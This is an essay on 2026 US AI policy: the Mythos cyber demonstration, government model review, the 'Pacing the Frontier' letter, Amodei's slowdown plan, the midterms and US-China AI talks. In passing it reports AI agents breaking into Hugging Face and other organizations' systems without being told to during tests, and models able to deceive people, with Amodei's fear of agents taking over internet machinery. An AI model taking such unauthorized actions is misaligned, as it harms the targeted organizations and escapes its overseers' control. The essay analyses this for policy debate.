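Mythos also came with a demonstration that a person with no technical training could follow. In one of Anthropic's tests, it broke into a web browser in a way that would let a hacker's site read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. A Treasury official can see why that matters without a theory of intelligence. GPT-5 made real progress on METR's graph, but to see why that mattered, an official would have had to know what a time horizon was and trust the people who measured it.

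The threat was to institutions that particular officials have a duty to protect. Regulators already required banks to hold some capital against losses from cyberattacks, so Bessent and Powell had legal powers and expert staff, and they knew whom to call. A warning that AI may transform the world within five years concerns far more than a warning about browsers does, but no department has comparable responsibility for AGI.

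Firsthand experience of a product turned out to be a poor guide to the trend. Altman told Congress in 2023 that releasing models gradually helps people adjust because they can try the technology themselves. When millions of people tried GPT-5, many of them noticed the launch's faulty software and tight limits. Hardly anyone tried Mythos, so few people were disappointed by it, and officials took it seriously with very little experience of it.

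Holding the model back also made Anthropic's claim more credible, because the company gave up sales. The announcement partly made up for this by bringing enormous publicity and a close relationship with some of the largest companies in the country. Even so, withholding the model was better evidence than a press release for a model already on sale.

Two cases aren't enough to tell which of these causes mattered most, because they all pushed in the same direction each time. The name and the bad launch plausibly explain most of the reaction to GPT-5, while the demonstration and the threat to banks plausibly explain most of the reaction to Mythos. A flawless GPT-5 launch would probably have prevented the talk of a slowdown, but it's hard to imagine it leading the Treasury secretary to warn bankers.

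### A stronger case for both racing and regulating

Mythos strengthened both the case for regulation and the view of AI as a race with China. Officials wanted to test and restrict the most capable models, and they most often cited what China might do with those models or might gain if the United States didn't use them.

The two aims conflict over how long a release can be delayed. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, told GZERO Media that Washington can risk holding back a model only while China is several months from building its own. In April, Epoch AI put the Chinese lag at about seven months. A 30-day review would use up at most a seventh of that, and the 90 days in the earlier drafts at most three-sevenths. If the lag were only two months, as the boldest readings of Kimi K3 later implied, it would be shorter than a 90-day review. These are upper limits because a company can keep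 training its next model while the government examines the current one. The delay affects who can use a model more than who is ahead in research.

The race argument therefore weakened the rules but did not prevent them. Trump dropped the stricter order because he feared it would hurt American competitiveness, but he signed another that arranged for government review, an idea his administration had dismissed a year earlier.

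The June 12 order conflicts with the goal of winning the race for market share. Sacks wanted the world to run on American technology, but the Commerce Department cut off every foreign user of two leading American models with almost no notice. It treated the models more as weapons to keep from an enemy than as products to sell. A foreign bank or hospital that depended on Fable would have had good reason to consider a Chinese open-weight model, which no government can switch off.

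After April, it became harder to dismiss AI as hype on the grounds that today's models are too unreliable to be dangerous. An official could still think AGI is decades away while accepting that a model can break into a bank. The bank meeting was plainly a response to Mythos, but the rest of the administration's shift probably had several causes. The administration was also under pressure from voters, who were increasingly worried about jobs and about data centers raising their electricity bills, and McGuire thought that refusing all regulation would soon be politically untenable.

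### Congress after the July incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during a cybersecurity test some of its AI agents had broken into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face without being told to. Until then lawmakers had mostly worried about what people might do with a model like Mythos. The incident gave them an example of AI systems causing harm on their own.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, responded with the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require the leading AI companies to build a way to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). On September 10, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened a Senate investigation into OpenAI. The same day, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked the company to give federal cybersecurity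 agencies the information they need to judge its models' safety. Bernie Sanders went further and proposed a ban on superintelligence.

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on September 30, which Altman declined to attend. Hawley wanted companies to pay for damage that their systems cause, saying "if you break it, you pay for it." Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said existing law might not be enough because criminal statutes usually depend on proving that a person intended the act, which is difficult when an AI agent did it. He suggested strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless, for agents that cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

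Senators brought up China even though it had nothing to do with the incident. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place" because slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but opposed a pause. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," she said. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China would let rogue agents loose in its own economy, given how tightly its government restricts the internet.

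Gallego's point is a good answer to the idea that Beijing would tolerate chaos, but it is weaker against the fear that a Chinese laboratory might take risks out of public view. Peters and Ernst were objecting to a slowdown, which is different from liability. A company that has to pay for break-ins can still develop models as fast as it likes, as long as it contains them, and the rule might delay a careful company very little. A senator can therefore believe wholeheartedly in the race and still support Hawley.

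Letters, hearings and new bills take little effort, so they are weak evidence that laws will follow. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) reports that in 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and safeguards over three years, and that Congress has done little about it since. But Hawley's investigation showed that a leading Republican was willing to pursue an American AI company over safety while his party's president was still promising to dominate the industry.

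### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind internet encryption. They had told the government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. In their joint statement (Anthropic 2026), the companies wrote that the findings were no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards that the government wants everyone to adopt. Both companies now plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had intended.

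Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) write in *The world is not ending* that the announcement followed a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. The National Security Agency had urged a faster switch on December 2 but had not given the companies' explanation. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) treated the joint statement as a strong sign that encryption was not about to collapse.

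It is too early to judge the political effect. The discovery, like Mythos, concerns systems that officials have a duty to protect, including banks and military networks. But this time the government had already approved a remedy, and there has been no public demonstration because the companies are keeping their methods secret. Supporters of the race can cite the statement's line that "American labs are not the only research labs." An official could take it as a reason to move to new encryption quickly, to keep American models away from China, or to talk to Beijing about a shared danger.

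The discovery exposes a limit of the June order. The order gives the government 30 days of access shortly before a developer shares a model with outside partners, but Anthropic and OpenAI used models they had not released at all to find these weaknesses. Officials learned of the weaknesses because the companies chose to report them. If Congress or the White House now asks for access to models still inside the laboratory, the statement will have affected policy more than its reassuring tone suggests.

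## Slowing down, elections and talks with Beijing in 2026

Until 2026, most of the people who wanted to slow AI down were academics, longtime skeptics and residents who opposed data centers. Officials who saw AI as a race with China could say these critics didn't understand how close the competition was. That became harder to argue in July 2026, when some of the executives and chief scientists in the race asked for a way to slow it.

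### The letter from inside the companies

On July 28, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked Washington to support an international effort to find ways, through both technology and policy, of controlling how fast automated AI development advances, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark signed it. By the next day, it had more than 1,200 signatories.

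The signatories asked for less than some headlines suggested. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they wanted the means to slow development if that ever became necessary. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, admired the drafting for this reason. The letter separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one, avoided the words "pause" and "shutdown", and did not spell out the full danger its drafters feared. Such careful wording attracts signatures but makes them harder to interpret, because a person could sign without wanting anyone to slow down in 2026.

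The signatories acknowledged that no company could risk slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this problem to a prisoner's dilemma, and RAND's model of the race applies the same idea to countries. Congress could end the dilemma among American companies with one law that binds them all, but no legislature can bind both Google and DeepSeek. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that week that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI, and that his company had helped shape the letter's language.

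State politicians made the request to the companies instead of to Washington. On September 4, the politicians who had led the drafting of three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to coordinate. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published, they wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

### Amodei's three steps

The subject reached a much larger audience in the second week of September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). On September 9 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems during security tests. Two days later, the moderator of a Washington panel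 read out a Wall Street Journal headline, "Congress is suddenly waking up to the AI doomsday threat" (Hendrix, *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*, 2026).

On September 12 Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, which showed him what a badly aligned group of agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

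His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would be legally difficult without the government's help.
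3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

Amodei had not supported earlier calls for a pause. He wrote that models in 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behavior from them. By 2026 models could deceive people and attack computers, so researchers had plenty to study. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reached critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

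### How the plan treats China

Amodei still wanted to compete with China. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he asked Washington to keep China from buying powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and rented computing power. He also wanted the government to stop Chinese laboratories from training on the outputs of American models.

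The fullest account of his terms for an agreement is *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). It reports that he warned against a deal in which the United States limits itself and China only promises to. He therefore wanted strict verification, and he wanted any slowdown to protect the lead of the United States and its allies, at least in the near term.

Chip controls are central to this plan because American companies can't gain much time by slowing down alone. The most they can delay their own progress before China catches up is the length of their lead. Suppose they lead by seven months, roughly Epoch AI's estimate in April. If they halve their speed and Chinese companies do not, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after 14 months. By then the Americans have delayed their own progress by seven months, and the limit is the same at any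 other reduced speed. Amodei wants to gain a year or two and still be ahead afterward, so most of that time has to come from slowing China down, either by agreement or by keeping chips from it.

The calculation assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Chinese laboratories rely heavily on distillation and published American methods, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the Americans could gain more than seven months. People who accuse China of reaching the frontier by copying therefore have less reason than others to fear that it would overtake an American industry that slowed down, though they seldom draw that conclusion.

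In May, the week Trump was in Beijing, Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. The events of the summer changed Amodei's mind about the speed of AI development but hardly changed his view of China. He told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China". Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes the remark as proof that Amodei is promoting an AI cold war.

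In November, Amodei (2026) restated the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He now proposed a law with "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He wanted to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

### The replies from Washington

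President Trump answered the day after the September essay appeared. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that he likened AI's critics to "very negative forces" who describe scenarios that would not happen. He said that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it there, and that his answer to the risks was to "put guardrails" in place.

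House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said the same day that Congress would not lead the effort to regulate AI safety. He accepted that AI needed guardrails but called losing the American edge a "national security threat". Two days later he said that a moratorium would give that edge to China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories held accountable for what they create but also thought it important to stay ahead.

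Johnson attacked a proposal Amodei had not made. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and he would limit any slowdown to preserve the American lead. Johnson's trust in self-regulation is also an odd reply to companies that had just said they could not slow down by themselves. His objection has some force against the second step, though, because a limit that binds only democracies takes effect immediately, with no guarantee that China will comply.

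David Sacks, no longer in the White House, argued that OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down on their own if they really thought their models were dangerous, and that giving up some performance for reliability would be good business. This is a fair challenge, since Anthropic had committed to outside evaluators but not to a slower pace. But Sacks overlooks the reason the companies gave for not slowing down alone. They said that a firm that does so loses customers to one that doesn't, and the danger remains.

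The essay also had supporters, including Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The column *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) took Trump's side. In April, a source close to Anthropic's talks with the White House had also used the phrase "a gift to China" to argue for giving the government Mythos.

In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Thompson (2026) described an argument he kept hearing, that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't. The argument depends heavily on the claim that China won't slow down, and Thompson noticed that many of the people who made this claim began by saying they were not experts on China.

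By Amodei's account, the White House later supported part of what he wanted, issuing an Accord on Super Intelligence that advocated something like his first step across the industry. Outside evaluators delay a company only slightly, so an official who believes in the race can accept them, and the main dispute is over limits on speed.

### What voters wanted

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on jobs lost to AI, electricity bills that people blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. These domestic concerns gave voters a reason to ask how the race with China was harming them.

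*From Chip War to Cold War?* (Liu and Werner, 2026), published in the left-leaning magazine n+1, reads the election result as a rejection of both international conflict and the rush to develop AI. It says the first thing elites wanted to discuss afterward was nonetheless a larger conflict and a faster rollout. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* is more cautious, concluding that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. On this reading, the election changed who will write AI laws but is poor evidence of what the country thinks of the AI race with China.

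Transformer's reading is the safer one, because a wave that large had many causes. But Liu and Werner are right that AI is unpopular. In May Axios reported a University of Pennsylvania poll in which only 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade. Yet most people in RAND's survey of the public a year earlier considered American leadership in AI important, so many presumably want their country to be ahead but don't want a data center nearby.

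The three complaints conflict with the race to different degrees. The complaint about electricity bills conflicts with it most, because building data centers quickly is central to nearly every version of the race. At the September panel, Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations cited a data center in Memphis that had terrible effects on people living nearby. She said the permitting rules that would have protected them already existed, but officials had rushed past them to support the technology. The complaint about job losses conflicts with the goal of having American businesses adopt AI as fast as possible. Rules about children and chatbots would hardly affect frontier research, so a legislator can support both those rules and the race.

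None of the complaints gives voters a reason to oppose restricting China. A ban on chip exports doesn't raise anyone's electricity bill, and it may leave more chips for American customers. Voters' concerns therefore weaken the race as an argument for deregulation at home much more than as an argument for export controls. Consistent with this, the House chairmen's report on Chinese models, the rule on rented chips and the defense bill's limits on exports all appeared within about five weeks after the election. Democrats such as Gregory Meeks and Ro Khanna, who want a tougher policy on chips and Chinese models, will be in the House majority in January.

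Before the election, supporters of the race with China had tried to use it as an argument against opponents of data centers. In March Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called for a national moratorium on new ones. A month later Sanders held a discussion on the existential threat of AI with two Chinese academics, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Bessent replied that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

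An opinion piece, the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026), went much further and suggested that Beijing was orchestrating a campaign against data centers through Sanders. Its evidence is that two professors were guests at a public discussion of extinction. Their presence there doesn't explain why people in Ohio or Tennessee complain about their bills. Such arguments haven't kept AI's costs out of the election campaign, which suggests that they have limited appeal to voters.

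The results of the campaign spending are hard to interpret. Rival political committees aligned with Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on races, and Transformer found that the industry's groups did poorly while pro-safety groups did well. Voters may have preferred safety, or the pro-safety groups may have backed more of the candidates who would have won anyway in a Democratic year. Comparing similar districts with and without heavy AI-related campaign spending would help separate these explanations.

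Transformer thought the election result had made strong AI legislation much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Companies that argue at those hearings that regulation helps China will probably have to show how a particular rule would do so.

### Three meetings with Xi Jinping

Trump met China's president three times in 2026, and AI became more prominent each time. The agenda in Beijing in May covered trade, rare-earth metals, Taiwan and Iran, and the two leaders paid little attention to AI, according to the Washington Examiner. But Bessent told CNBC during the visit that the two countries would set up some sort of protocol on AI safety.

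*Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported ten days before the September summit in Washington that neither leader seemed interested in a slowdown. The United States instead announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Amodei, citing a White House fact sheet, called the channel a hotline and applauded it.

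The leaders met again in November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific economies. Catherine Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front* reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries would keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included that commitment.

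| Meeting in 2026 | Commitment on AI | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A protocol on AI safety, still to be set up | Bessent, in a television interview |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | A US announcement and a White House fact sheet |
| Shenzhen, November | Some "joint guardrails" | Trump, without details |
| Shenzhen, November | AI "always under human control" | China's account of the talks |
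| Shenzhen, November | People take part in all military decisions made with AI | Bessent; absent from the written statements |

The September commitments are the firmest but also the least demanding, because a channel for incidents doesn't require anyone to build less or more slowly. The November commitment on military decisions would be much larger, because both armed forces are buying systems that act faster than people can. It would also go beyond the 2024 affirmation by Joe Biden and Xi that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But only one side has described this oral agreement, which makes it easy to forget or deny, and "take part" could mean anything from approving each strike to switching a system on.

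China may want something different from the talks than Amodei does. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI's dangers that put social stability first. According to the summary in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026), Chen feared deepfakes and influence operations most and cyberattacks second, and did not mention human extinction. An agreement to slow down for fear of losing control of AI would therefore be based on a danger that Chen did not list.

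Cyberattacks worry both governments. Shortly before the summit, a small California company showed how AI tools could help someone carry out a major breach of WeChat, the app much of daily life in China depends on. Tencent, which owns WeChat, has since reduced the risk. A working incident channel would let either government warn the other about such a flaw, or explain that an attack came from a runaway AI agent rather than an army. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise lacked this information.

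### Talking and racing at once

Officials can want to beat China and also negotiate with it without contradicting themselves. Senator Jim Banks, who wants to withhold advanced chips, wrote to the administration in May of a "dual mandate" to win the race and to manage the security problems along the way. The two countries can compete and still agree to report accidents to each other, because reporting an accident doesn't reduce either side's lead.

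Bessent went further in May, saying that the protocol was possible only because the United States was ahead. Presumably he meant that China has a reason to listen to the leader, and that the leader can discuss safety without fearing that talks will trap it in second place. This reasoning is convenient for an official who has to defend both policies, because he can present any measure that preserves the lead as also promoting peace.

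Events since May give Bessent's claim little support. Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in July, and the two governments then set up the dialogue and the incident channel. The United States was still ahead, so this does not refute him, but talks evidently became easier while the lead was shrinking. The Cold War offers examples for both sides. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, when the United States had far more nuclear weapons. They first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. A lead may not hinder an agreement about accidents, but a country that is behind has good reason to refuse limits that would keep it behind.

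Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should bargain with the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both sides. Amodei would instead keep export controls in place while the two countries coordinated. That is safer if China cheats, but it gives him less to offer Beijing in return for slowing down, so China is less likely to sign.

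### "You want everyone else to slow down"

Chinese officials treated Amodei's September essay as American policy. The commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", as Stan reports, although Amodei had published it on his personal website and Trump had rejected it within a day. The foreign ministry called his warning about Chinese AI "fearmongering", according to the Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

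Commentators in the Global Times, a newspaper run by the Communist Party, argued that the quarrel in Washington was not real. In their view, both sides wanted to contain China, Trump and Johnson by going faster and Amodei by making others go slower. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, told Qi that once staying in front becomes difficult, "you want everyone else to slow down," and predicted that no American company would really do so itself. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. The Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) added that American companies were still expanding their computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares.

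The newspaper chose these experts, and they agree with one another and with the government, so the articles are better evidence of Beijing's message than of the range of Chinese opinion. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, for example, were willing to discuss existential risk at the US Capitol. The commentators still have a strong case on one point, because Amodei, Trump, Johnson and Bessent all want the United States to stay ahead. Amodei would even restrict China more tightly than Trump, who has let Nvidia sell H200 chips there.

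Their account of motives is weaker. A company that only wanted to hold back Chinese rivals could ask for export controls, as Anthropic had done for years, without inviting outside evaluators into its offices or proposing a legal limit on the pace of its own research. The two American camps also want different things from Beijing. If Trump's view prevails, China has little to decide except how fast to develop AI, whereas Amodei's third step would eventually require China's consent.

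Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Chen that AI governance should not become a way to lock in one country's existing advantage. That objection applies to any slowdown designed to protect the American lead, and an American official who wants China to agree to one will need an answer to it.
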